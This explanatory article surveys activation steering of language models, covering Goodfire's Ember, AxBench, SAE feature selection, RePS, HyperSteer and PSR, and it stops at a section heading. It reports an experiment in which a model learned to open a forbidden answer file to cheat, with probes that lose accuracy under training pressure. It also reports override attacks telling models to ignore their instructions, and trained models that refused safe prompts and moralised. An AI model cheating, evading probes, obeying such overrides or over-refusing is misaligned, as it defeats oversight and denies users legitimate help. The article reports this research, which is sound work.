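Goodfire named three early users of Ember: Rakuten, a large Japanese online retailer; Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour; and Haize Labs, which looks for ways to make models fail. Goodfire reported that its partners were activating relevant features to raise scores on safety benchmarks, extracting new scientific knowledge from specialised models, and investigating how models handle personal information. It did not say which partner was doing what, and it gave no figures.

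According to later accounts, Haize Labs used steering to probe models for weaknesses. Rakuten's use is the best documented, but it did not involve steering. In a February 2026 interview with Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, Goodfire's head of product, Myra Deng, said that Rakuten was checking its users' queries every day for personal information, to avoid passing on private data. The system does this by reading the model's internal state without changing it.

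Goodfire's own demonstrations also combined reading and steering. In one, Ember strengthened a refusal feature when it detected signs of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. Goodfire claimed that this made the model much more resistant to jailbreaks without reducing its performance or speed. In another, a simple decision tree classified the sentiment of financial text with 75% accuracy, using the values of only three features.

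### Auto Steer on exam questions

In February 2026, Sprejer and colleagues published the most direct test of whether Auto Steer worked better than prompting. They took 171 questions from the MMLU benchmark, three from each of its 57 subjects, and had both of Ember's Llama models reason step by step before choosing an answer. They also wrote 14 style requests. Ten were innocuous, such as being funny, concise, empathetic or diplomatic. The other four had some bearing on safety and asked the models to be persuasive, emotional, authoritative or misleading.

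The researchers tested each model on every pairing of question and request under four conditions. The control used the question alone. For prompting, they added the request to the question. For Auto Steer, they left the question unchanged and gave the request to Goodfire's tool. The fourth condition combined prompting and Auto Steer. Each model gave 9,576 replies in total.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the replies. It first broke each request into criteria and assigned points to them. For persuasiveness, for example, it allotted two points to clear argument, two to appeal to the audience and one to confidence. It then scored every reply separately for the behaviour and for coherence, each from 1 to 5. Measuring accuracy didn't require a judge because MMLU has an answer key.

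| Model | Condition | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Control | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompting | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Combined | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Control | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompting | 3.11 | 4.94 | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
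| Llama 3.3 70B | Combined | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer produced more of the requested behaviour than prompting, by 0.36 points on the small model and 0.46 on the large one, but few developers would accept the accompanying loss of accuracy and coherence for such a small gain. The small model was 20 percentage points less accurate than with prompting, and its average coherence fell to just over 2, which on the judge's scale describes a reply with some relevant ideas but no clear overall purpose. The large model was 13.5 percentage points less accurate.

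Sprejer and colleagues conclude that simple prompting gives the best overall balance. Their results support this, but prompting preserved the large model's abilities partly because it hardly changed the model's behaviour, raising the behaviour score by only 0.02 compared with no request. One reason is that exam answers are already formal and analytical, so the control scored 4.9 for being professional and at least 3.9 for being diplomatic, analytical or technical, which left little room to improve. Another is probably that a few words about style have little effect next to a question and an instruction to reason step by step. A fuller prompt, like those in AxBench, might have done better.

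The lost accuracy seems to come from the change to the activations, as the researchers also argue, rather than from the behaviour itself, such as joking while answering a chemistry question. On the small model, combining Auto Steer with a prompt had the highest behaviour score of any condition, yet coherence and accuracy were both higher than with Auto Steer alone. On the large model, adding the prompt also recovered some accuracy, but the behaviour score fell from 3.57 to 3.33. Nobody has explained why a prompt would strengthen the effect in one model and weaken it in the other.

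Accuracy also varied widely between behaviours. With Auto Steer on the small model, it stayed at about 61% for concise, diplomatic and persuasive replies, close to the control. It fell to 33.3% for emotional replies, 32.2% for humorous ones and 24.7% for educational ones, which is no better than guessing on questions with four options. On the large model, the motivational setting cut accuracy to 36.3%. A mismatch between style and task cannot explain all the worst cases, because "educational and accessible" is a natural style for a model that answers exam questions.

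Some of the lost accuracy may be due to formatting. The researchers counted a reply as wrong if it did not mark its final answer in the required way, and such replies were often incoherent. A steered model might therefore have worked out some answers that it failed to state properly, though this would not help a user. Across all replies, coherence and accuracy had a correlation of about 0.3. Replies with coherence scores near 1 were right 30–35% of the time, and those scoring 5 were right 70–90% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that steering disrupts the reasoning as well as the wording, but the support is fairly weak because a correlation of 0.3 leaves about nine-tenths of the variation in accuracy unexplained.

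The most important limitation is that Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer only at its default strength. They defend this as the setting that most users would get, and it is a fair test of the product. It is a much poorer test of feature steering in general, because weaker edits might have kept most of the accuracy. But weaker edits would presumably also have produced less of the behaviour, and Auto Steer's lead was already small. The researchers also suspect that the default may have suited the larger model better.

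One small judge assigned the behaviour scores with no human check, and a different judge could change a lead as narrow as 0.36 on a five-point scale. The 2.4-point drop in coherence is much harder to attribute to the judge, particularly since accuracy against the answer key also fell. The study covered only one steering tool, one family of models and one benchmark, and asking for humour or sympathy in a multiple-choice exam is a rather artificial test. The researchers reply that real products often need a tone that does not come naturally to the task, such as empathy in a medical answer.

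### An earlier test with open-ended prompts

An earlier, smaller experiment avoids the exam problem. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, Sprejer's forum post about a week-long project, reports tests of Auto Steer from January 2025, soon after Ember's launch. The tests covered ten behaviours, with 30 prompts for each. The prompts included requests to write a story about a cat or explain how a computer works, where a change of style makes sense. GPT-4o-mini was again the judge.

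On these prompts, plain instructions matched or beat Auto Steer for most behaviours without harming coherence. Auto Steer alone lowered coherence by about 0.6 points out of 5, much less than in the later study, although the scoring instructions were different. Combining the two methods produced the strongest behaviour, by about 0.4 points, but still reduced coherence. So Auto Steer's one advantage on exam questions, a higher behaviour score than prompting, did not appear on these prompts, where a short style request was easy to follow.

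In one failure the post describes, the request was to be more creative, and the model began a story about a magical forest with "Ideas ideas magical ideas forest ideas creative spark ideas". It wrote words about creativity instead of writing creatively. This is what one would expect if Auto Steer had picked features that respond to discussion of ideas and creativity, then strengthened them too much.

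The project also tried another way of choosing features, in which Ember's search returned the ten closest to the request and Llama 3.3 70B picked three and set their strengths. On the larger model, this simple method beat Auto Steer on both behaviour and coherence, so at least some of Auto Steer's weaker results came from how it chose its edits. The post suggests adding a penalty for lost fluency when the tool optimises feature values. Goodfire updated its software after these tests, so the results apply to an early version.

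### The end of the steering API

By April 2025, Goodfire was describing Ember as a general platform for interpreting many kinds of AI model, and the launch post as a record of an early application. In February 2026, the company added a notice to its older posts saying that the SAE demo and API "have been deprecated", which means developers should stop relying on them. Goodfire gave no reason in the notice and did not direct customers to a replacement.

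In an interview with Latent Space that month, Deng was asked how Goodfire decides what to work on. She said the company had tried steering with its first API, found that it "still fell short" of prompting and fine-tuning, and started over. She did not mention the deprecation, so it would be a guess to say that poor steering results ended the service, and even more speculative to say that outside benchmarks did.

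Goodfire had also found problems with SAEs. Deng said that when the company wanted to detect something specific, such as harmful intent, a probe (a small classifier) often worked better when trained on the model's raw activations than on SAE features. Rakuten's project was an exception, which she attributed to its noisy training data. Her colleague Mark Bissell said that a developer who wants to remove a particular behaviour has to hope that the SAE has learned a matching feature.

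The company had not given up on steering. In the same interview, Bissell steered Kimi K2, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters, while it was looking for a bug in a large program. He turned up feature 43205, and within seconds the model was reasoning and replying in Gen Z slang, while still using its software tools normally. Kimi K2 was much larger than either of the two models on Ember, but the demonstration was hastily built and included no measurements. When the conversation turned to the uses of real-time steering, Deng conceded that it was "not clear what the product is".

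### From steering models to training them

Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes its current product, Silico, which is for companies that train or fine-tune their own models. Silico combines a workspace for inspecting and debugging a model with an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on it. According to *Thinking in Silico*, a 2026 Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, Silico costs businesses $1,000 a month per user, and projects staffed by Goodfire's own researchers can easily cost millions. Ember charged by the token for a hosted model, and Silico's customers are a smaller group with much more money and expertise than Ember's.

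In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, another 2026 interview, Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, describes how the company's research has also moved away from treating concepts as separate dictionary entries. An SAE might have seven unrelated features for the days of the week, while the model arranges the days in something like a circle. Numbers can lie along a spiral, and a single SAE feature then picks out only a small patch of it. Steering by adding a feature's direction moves the activation in a straight line, which can easily leave the curve and put the model in a state it never normally enters. Goodfire's *Research* page lists a May 2026 paper on steering along such curves instead.

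Goodfire's most ambitious recent work uses internal signals during training, so that the finished model needs no steering. In the first demonstration, *Features as Rewards* (February 2026), Goodfire trained a probe to detect hallucinations, or made-up facts, and used its output as a reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own attempts.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, extended the idea in November. They add a penalty to whatever the model is already learning to minimise:

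L(θ) = R(θ) + λω(θ)

θ is the model's weights, R is the ordinary training objective, ω measures how far the model breaks a rule about some concept, and λ sets how much that matters. The rule can be that the model should not express the concept, such as harmful advice, or that it should not use the concept to reach its answer, such as an applicant's gender when screening job applications.

In the clearest experiment, the team trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on an arithmetic puzzle. A file in the model's working folder contained the target number, and the prompt told the model not to open it. The model could also take an honest shortcut, because the target was always the lowest number in a range given in the prompt. Under ordinary training, the model went from opening the file in about 15% of attempts to opening it in 100% within ten updates.

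The researchers then had the model make 32 attempts at a time, scored each one with a probe or vector for cheating, and deducted reward from attempts that scored above the group's average. The maximum reward was 1, and an attempt one standard deviation above the average lost up to 0.4. Cheating nearly vanished, and the model solved 96–98% of the puzzles honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts instead worked in only one of three runs.

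The effect carried over to chess puzzles, which the team had not used in training. The model with ordinary training opened a forbidden file of solutions 99% of the time, while the models with the penalty did so at most 0.4% of the time.

Another experiment compared the new method more directly with prompting and steering. The open model OLMo 3 becomes more sycophantic during a training stage in which it learns from pairs of better and worse replies, even though an LLM judge found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the examples. Fel and colleagues penalised the model for relying on a sycophancy direction, computed as a difference in means. This kept sycophancy near its earlier level and preserved almost all the gains in ability. Adding a steering vector during training had moderate success. Filtering the data and changing the training prompts did little more than slow the learning.

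A well-known danger of training against a probe is that the model may change so that the probe no longer detects the behaviour. When training adjusted the puzzle model's activations directly to lower the probe's score, the original probe's accuracy at spotting cheating fell from 98% to 57%, barely better than chance. When the team used the score only as a reward, accuracy fell only to 87–90%. A newly trained probe recovered 97–98% in every case, so the activations still contained the information. In a separate experiment on harmful requests, the reward method nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the models also refused 14–20% of safe prompts and, with much longer training, began to moralise.

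Unlike Ember, the new method requires developers to train the model, which steering was supposed to make unnecessary, and gives them no slider to adjust afterwards. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (TIME) that Goodfire has tried it only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Boston University, told him that the method "could be a breakthrough", but that its practical use will depend partly on whether the improvements justify the human effort of finding and interpreting the patterns inside each model.

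## AxBench, the benchmark on which prompting won

In January 2025, a month after Goodfire launched Ember, Wu and colleagues published AxBench, the first large comparison of steering against prompting and fine-tuning. Earlier tests of steering had covered only a few tasks, or had only involved having models continue a fixed phrase. Prompting had the highest average score on AxBench, and SAE features did worse than a plain difference in means. The paper appeared that July in the proceedings of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

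### How AxBench scores a method

Wu and colleagues took the concepts in AxBench from the labels that Neuronpedia gives to features of Google's SAEs for Gemma 2. They sampled 500 labels for each of four sites: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B (2 billion parameters) and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B (9 billion). Typical labels are "references to rental services and associated equipment" and "terms related to root in mathematical contexts". About two-thirds of the concepts concern ordinary text, and the rest concern code or mathematics.

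Each concept has 144 training examples. Half are replies that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept, and the other half are ordinary replies from the Gemma model itself. A full set costs about $0.008. The basic SAE method needs none of these examples, because it uses the feature that the concept's label came from.

In the steering test, the model answers ten requests from Alpaca-Eval, a collection of everyday instructions, while the method pushes it towards the concept. For example, it might have to explain natural selection while expressing positive sentiments. For each steering method, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, from 0.2 to 5 times a maximum activation. They used five of the requests to choose the best strength for each concept and scored the method on the other five.

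GPT-4o-mini also served as the judge. It scored each reply from 0 to 2 on the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and Eiffel Tower Llama later used the same three scores. Wu and colleagues first asked for a single overall rating, but the judge usually overlooked a missing concept if the reply followed the instruction. They added the fluency score because a model could otherwise score well with disconnected words about the right subjects.

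The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give

3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 3/2 = 1.5

and a zero on any of the three makes the total zero. Jørgensen and Hansen give examples of both from their own later tests. With an alcohol feature turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned about excessive drinking. The judge gave it 1 for fluency and 2 for each of the others, so it scored 1.5. With a China feature turned up, the model answered a question about what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That reply scored 2 for the concept and 0 for the instruction, so its total was 0.

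### The results

| Method | Average | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.701 | 0.722 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.637 | 0.641 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.633 | 0.509 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.297 | 0.178 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
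| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.091 |

An average of 0.165 means that most of the SAE replies scored zero. If the successful ones scored about 1.2, only around one in seven succeeded. The gap between SAEs and difference in means is smaller when they are compared concept by concept. Difference in means beat the SAE on 58.7% of concepts, counting a tie as half a win, while prompting beat the SAE on 94.5%.

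Wu and colleagues class LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains small edits to the activations at several layers. It could just as well be classed as elaborate steering, which would make its 0.741 the best steering score. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against steering with a simple vector at one layer than against changing activations in general.

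Prompting's lead comes entirely from the larger model. On Gemma-2-2B, it roughly tied with LoReFT, and ReFT-r1 was close behind at layer 10. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting's score rose by about half, while LoRA's fell slightly. This is likely because the larger model is better at following instructions. A prompt depends on the model understanding it and acting on it, whereas a steering vector shifts the model's activations in the same way however well the model follows instructions.

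### How ReFT-r1 learns a direction

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, was the strongest of the single-vector methods. It learns one direction, w, that serves both to detect a concept and to steer towards it. For each token's activation hᵢ, the detection value is

aᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ · w)

During training, the method averages the k largest detection values in the text and calls the result m. It then changes every activation to

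hᵢ → hᵢ + mw

If four tokens have detection values of 0, 6, 1 and 4, and k is 2, then m is 5, so the method adds 5w to all four activations. Training adjusts w so that this change makes the example replies more probable. It also penalises the detection values outside the top k, here 0 and 1, so that only a few relevant tokens have high values and the rest stay near zero.

This trains w to do both jobs at once. If w doesn't respond to the concept, m is close to zero and the steering does nothing. If w responds but doesn't usefully change the output, the replies don't become more probable. After training, a developer drops m and adds αw at any chosen strength, as with any other steering vector.

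### Why the best detectors steered badly

AxBench also tests how well each method can tell passages that contain a concept from passages that do not. Wu and colleagues scored this with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Difference in means scored 0.942, a linear probe (a classifier that learns one direction) 0.940 and ReFT-r1 0.938, effectively a tie. On steering, the same three methods scored 0.239, 0.098 and 0.543.

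A small example suggests why the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best direction for steering it. Suppose an activation has two numbers, (s + n, n), where s is the strength of the concept and n is something unrelated, such as formality. The best detector is the direction (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first leaves exactly s. But adding (1, −1) to the activation also lowers n, which makes the model less formal. Adding (1, 0) changes only the concept. A difference in means would find this direction if the examples with and without the concept were equally formal on average, but training a probe only to classify would not favor it.

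Jørgensen and Hansen similarly expect an SAE's decoder directions to represent concepts more cleanly than its encoder directions, which may also be cancelling out unrelated signals. Wu and colleagues steered with the decoder directions, so this difference cannot explain the SAEs' low score.

AxBench also tried searching each SAE for the feature that best separated the 144 training examples. This improved detection from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) confirms across several steering methods and tasks that picking the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour does not give the best steering.

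### Choosing features by what they do

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, May 2025) offered an explanation. Some features mainly detect patterns in the text the model reads, others mainly influence the text it writes, and few do both. The paper measured the two roles separately.

They first convert a feature's direction straight into token scores, skipping the model's remaining layers, and list the 20 highest-scoring tokens. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they turn the feature up strongly while the model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience," and look at what it would write next. They take the listed token that the model now ranks highest and calculate

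(1 − r/V) × p

where r is its rank, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and p is its probability. The output score is this value minus the same value without steering. If a listed token goes from almost impossible to the model's first choice, with a probability of 0.8, the feature scores about 0.8.

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of nearly zero. Turning it up had no visible effect at moderate strengths, and at high strength the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as though continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and turning it up made the model write a sensible sentence about a girl with messy hair. Neuronpedia's labels come mostly from the texts that activate a feature, so anyone relying on them would see the first feature as the safer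 choice.

Features that detect a concept in the input are most common in the first half of the model, and features that write it to the output are most common in the last third. Arad and colleagues then ran the AxBench concepts on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The average score rose to 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the original benchmark. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement.

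The filter accounts for only part of that. In their own setup, SAEs scored 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31 without the filter, which improved those scores by 86% and 21%. Unlike the original, their setup used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, sampled the model's words less randomly, and took many of the requests from other collections.

They also averaged each of the three scores over a concept's five replies before taking the harmonic mean. Suppose one reply scores 0, 2 and 2, and another scores 2, 0 and 2. AxBench gives both zero. Averaging first gives 1, 1 and 2, which has a harmonic mean of 1.2, even though neither reply did what the developer wanted.

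A larger problem for practical use is that the filter drops concepts whose original features steer badly and does not find better features for them. A developer who wants one of those concepts still lacks a feature that steers well, but the output score, which takes about six seconds to compute, would warn them before they built anything on the original feature.

### Better labels for the same features

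The poor labels are the most obvious objection to the SAE result, and Wu and colleagues raised it themselves. Every concept in AxBench is an SAE label, which guarantees that a feature exists for it. But a wrong label puts only the SAE at a disadvantage. LoRA and ReFT-r1 are trained on examples of whatever the label describes, and prompting uses the description directly, while the SAE method uses a feature that does something else. The SAEs for Gemma-2-2B were also at a disadvantage because they had been trained on the base model, as none existed for the instruction-tuned version being tested.

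In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen tested the objection by relabelling features with tags that people had written. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". Their method has four steps:

1. Measure how often each feature is active across the tokens of each post.
2. Use that frequency to predict the post's tags, and score how well each feature matches each tag.
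3. Discard tags with fewer than 50 posts, and features with an output score below 0.001.
4. Keep the 50 best matches of feature and tag.

They then steered Gemma-2-9B with the matched features at layers 17 and 32. They tried 20 strengths for each feature and used 20 requests per feature, which makes the choice of strength more reliable than the original five did. On several forums, the SAEs scored roughly 0.6, about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark. They describe this as still "not fully competitive with prompting".

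Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels. The scores were close to those in the original benchmark, so a more generous judge or an easier setup probably doesn't explain the improvement. But in Arad and colleagues' experiment, unfiltered SAEs had already scored well above the original benchmark. The output score made only a modest difference in Jørgensen and Hansen's experiment, and features that passed the tag matching without it still steered well.

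The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it seems because nobody ran LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting did better on the tags than on the Neuronpedia labels, probably because "baseball" is a simpler request than "references to rental services and associated equipment", and LoRA might well have done better too. The comparison is also weaker because the 50 best matches are concepts for which the SAE is known to have a good feature.

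The original LoRA score on AxBench was low, at about 0.64 with Gemma-2-2B. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a LoRA that scored 0.914 on the same concepts and model, with a learning rate chosen for the steering score. That score is also well above the 0.70 to 0.73 that Wu and colleagues measured for prompting on this model, so AxBench is poor evidence that prompting beats well-tuned fine-tuning on small models.

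The relabelling did not carry over to another model family either. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the SAEs available for it. They regard feature steering as "an exercise in controlled damage" that is more useful to researchers for checking what a feature does than it is in production.

### Whether prompting had an unfair advantage

Jørgensen and Hansen remark that the prompt baseline "can seem unfair", because developers had trained the model to follow instructions. This is a reasonable scientific complaint, since a low score relative to prompting does not show that SAEs have failed to find directions that matter inside the model. But it makes no difference to someone choosing a tool, because the model already comes with instruction training and a developer has no reason to give up its benefits for a fairer comparison.

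The prompts in AxBench were also better than many users would write. GPT-4o-mini wrote one for each concept, following instructions that the prompt should make the model mention the concept even where it seemed out of place. The prompt could also include examples. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma-2-9B and got prompts averaging 93 tokens and a score of 1.079, almost identical to the original 1.075. A cruder prompt might have scored lower, but the one-line instruction in the Eiffel Tower experiment still beat steering easily.

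A more serious concern is that GPT-4o-mini wrote the prompts, wrote the training examples and judged the replies. Gemma wrote all the replies, however, which limits how much the judge could favour its own style. The steering methods also had an advantage, because the benchmark used the judge to choose their steering strengths, while prompting had one attempt with nothing to adjust.

The judge makes mistakes. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered a model towards Spain, it produced a code sample with its comment and message in Spanish, which the judge scored 0 for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students tended to give some scores higher than the judge did, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one method. Such errors add noise and could explain a gap of a few hundredths, but prompting led the original SAEs by about 0.9 on the larger model.

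Another objection is that AxBench starts from written labels, so it includes only concepts that someone can name. This suits prompting, which needs only a description. It leaves out the use of SAEs that Templeton and colleagues expected to matter most, which is finding concepts that a developer would not have thought to specify. Most developers know what they want and can describe it, so AxBench covers the common case, though results may differ for targets as broad as a personality or a tone. It provides little evidence about whether browsing features could give someone a better idea of what to ask for.

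### Training a vector to compete with prompting

The remaining objection is that the models tested, at 2 and 9 billion parameters, are small. In May 2025, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues) extended the test to 27 billion parameters and also found that trained vectors work much better than AxBench's results had suggested.

One of the original methods learned a vector that made replies containing the concept more probable. It averaged 0.026, the worst score in the benchmark. Wu, Yu and colleagues retrained vectors of this kind with the same objective, but varied their strength at random during training and searched more thoroughly for good training settings. The new vectors average 0.65 across the same four sites, higher than ReFT-r1. Wu and colleagues had chosen the training settings for the original vectors by how well they detected concepts, which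 turned out to be a poor predictor of how well they steered.

Their new objective, RePS (reference-free preference steering), raises the scores further by using pairs of replies to the same request. One reply, y₊, contains the concept, and the other, y, does not. While the vector is pushing the model towards the concept, training rewards it for preferring y₊. With the vector's direction removed from the activations, training rewards it for preferring y. If L is the average log-probability per token of a reply, the two preferences are

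D₁ = β₁L(y₊) − L(y), with steering

D₂ = β₂L(y) − L(y₊), with the direction removed

and training minimises

−log σ(D₁) − log σ(D₂)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights β₁ and β₂ are at least 1, and grow when the unsteered model finds the preferred reply much less likely than the other one. Removing a direction means subtracting whatever positive amount of it the activation contains. If the direction is (1, 0, 0), the activation (4, 1, 2) becomes (0, 1, 2).

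An older method, BiPO, also learned from pairs but kept the steered model close to the original. It scored only about 0.2. Wu, Yu and colleagues argue that this constraint defeats the purpose of steering, since an unsteered model would almost never mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming.

| Model and site | Prompting | RePS vector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.756 |
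| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.606 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.892 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.624 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.486 | 1.230 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.547 | 1.269 |

The tests on the two largest models used 100 concepts and allowed much longer replies, so their scores are not comparable with the others, but steering and prompting can be compared fairly within each row. The vector achieves 82–83% of the prompting score at the better layer of the 9B model and on both larger models, so the relative gap did not change much with model size. The choice of layer matters a great deal, since moving the vector from layer 20 to layer 31 of the 9B model lowered its score by almost a third.

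Wu, Yu and colleagues also reversed the vectors to keep a concept out of the replies. Prompting was again better in ordinary use, scoring 1.297 to the vectors' 1.035 on the 12B model. The vectors did better when users tried to override the developer. The team tested this with 20 concrete rules that a program could check, and wrote user messages telling the model to ignore its instructions. On the 12B model, the prompt's score fell to 0.427, or 0.171 if it came after the user's message, while the vector scored 0.870. On the 27B model, the prompt scored 0.275, or 0.135 if it came after the user's message, and the vector scored 0.734.

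Users could more easily persuade the larger models to ignore their instructions, which fits the explanation that prompting improved with size because a model that follows a developer's instructions well also follows a user's. These results are much stronger evidence that steering resists being overridden than Golden Gate Claude's failure to stop mentioning the bridge. But steering's advantage depends on the attack. When users instead filled the prompt with examples of the rule being broken, the vector did no better than an instruction placed after the user's message, though a model tends to reveal an instruction placed there.

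### Making vectors from a description

A trained vector still requires a set of examples and a training run for each new concept. In *HyperSteer* (June 2025), Sun, Baskaran and colleagues tried to remove this requirement by training a second network to generate the vectors. A developer types a description such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", and the network returns a vector to add to the model's activations.

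Sun and colleagues built the second network from a copy of the Gemma model with some of its later layers removed. They trained it on about 16,000 concepts from AxBench to produce vectors that made the example replies more probable. In the best version, the network takes both the concept's description and the main model's activations on the user's request as input, so the same concept gets a different vector for each request.

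HyperSteer scored 0.742 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.091 on Gemma-2-9B when tested with new requests on concepts from its training set. Prompting scored about the same, at 0.731 and 1.075. On concepts outside the training set, HyperSteer scored 0.608 and 0.934, while prompting scored 0.762 and 1.091. Prompting is clearly ahead in this second comparison, which is the relevant one for a developer with a new concept. HyperSteer still beat ReFT-r1, which had trained on examples of each concept it was tested on.

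A version that read only the description, and so produced one fixed vector per concept, scored 0.633 on new concepts with the 9B model, compared with 0.934 for the version that also read the request. Ordinary steering vectors may therefore be weak partly because they make the same change for every request, while a model can apply a written instruction differently each time.

More training concepts would probably help, but with diminishing returns, because the score rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of concepts was multiplied by the same factor. HyperSteer is also less simple than ordinary steering, since it needs a large second network as well as access to the main model's activations. Its input is the kind of description that the main model could have taken directly as a prompt.

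### Side effects that the score misses

AxBench measures damage only through fluency and relevance to the instruction. When scoring relevance, the judge must decide whether a reply is on topic and disregard how informative it is. A fluent answer about natural selection that gets the biology wrong can still score full marks. This probably makes steering look better than it is, given how much Auto Steer lowered the Llama models' accuracy on exam questions.

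Yang and colleagues filled this gap in October 2026 by rerunning the 500 concepts on the same two Gemma 2 models and adding tests of knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. Any activation steering method that put more of the concept into the replies than an LLM-written prompt also caused more side effects overall. Methods that trained their intervention generally had a better balance between concept and side effects than those that computed a direction straight from activations. Steering often still produced the concept when the requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, but the replies lost more fluency and relevance than in English.

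Some newer methods beat prompting on AxBench's own score, including one from Heyman and Vandeputte that imitates a prompt's effect on the activations. When Yang and colleagues tested that method, it too got more of the concept into the replies only with greater side effects.

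## Steering methods that copy what a prompt does

An ordinary steering vector makes the same change at every token. In May 2026, Heyman and Vandeputte showed that the change a prompt makes varies from token to token, and they trained a steering method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), to imitate this effect.

### A prompt as a change to activations

To measure a prompt's effect, Heyman and Vandeputte first have the model write a reply with an instruction in its prompt, such as an instruction to flatter the user. They then run the same reply through the model without the instruction and compare the activations. The words of the reply are identical in both runs, so any difference at token i comes from the instruction:

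Δᵢ = hᵢ (with the instruction) − hᵢ (without it)

Adding Δᵢ to the second run's activations would turn them into the first run's. A prompt is therefore a form of activation steering, but one that the model computes afresh at every token. The usual kind, constant steering, adds the same vector throughout:

hᵢ → hᵢ + αv

An instruction to be sycophantic strongly affected some tokens in replies from the small open model Llama-3.2-3B and barely affected others. The effect was consistently larger at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could turn towards or away from flattery. Other models and traits showed similar variation.

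This suggests one reason why constant steering damages text. Many tokens, such as the second half of a long word, follow almost automatically from what came before. Steering these tokens doesn't change how flattering the text is, but it can still garble the word.

### How PSR sets the strength at each token

PSR keeps a single direction v but computes a separate strength for each token from that token's own activation:

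hᵢ → hᵢ + α λ(hᵢ) v

λ(hᵢ) = ReLU(w · hᵢ + b)

Suppose w · hᵢ + b is −2, 0.5 and 3 at three tokens. ReLU turns the −2 into zero, so with α = 1, PSR adds nothing at the first token, 0.5v at the second and 3v at the third. Constant steering would add v at all three.

The design assumes that all of a prompt's changes point in one direction, and that a token's activation contains enough information to tell how large the change should be. To train PSR on a personality trait, Heyman and Vandeputte follow these steps:

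1. Pair each of 20 questions with five instructions that ask for the trait, which gives 100 prompts with an instruction and a matching version of each without one.
2. Have the model answer each prompt with an instruction ten times.
3. Use LLM judges to discard replies that are incoherent or lack the trait.
4. Run each remaining reply through the model twice, once with the instruction and once with PSR in its place.
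5. Adjust w, b and v to shrink the squared difference between the two sets of activations.

Instead of the last step, the developer can adjust them so that the steered model assigns the reply a higher probability, without requiring the activations to match. During training, α is the judge's score for how strongly the reply shows the trait. Afterwards, the developer can set α to any value, as with other steering methods.

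One version of PSR acts on a single layer and another on every layer, each with its own w, b and v. The every-layer version can imitate the prompt very closely. On the sycophancy test with Llama-3.2-3B, it produced activations from layer 10 onwards that were closer to the original prompt's than those produced by a differently worded instruction for the same trait. However, Heyman and Vandeputte found that two every-layer methods could produce similar activations with quite different vectors, so a developer cannot treat the learned vectors as an explanation of how the prompt works.

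### Results on AxBench and personality traits

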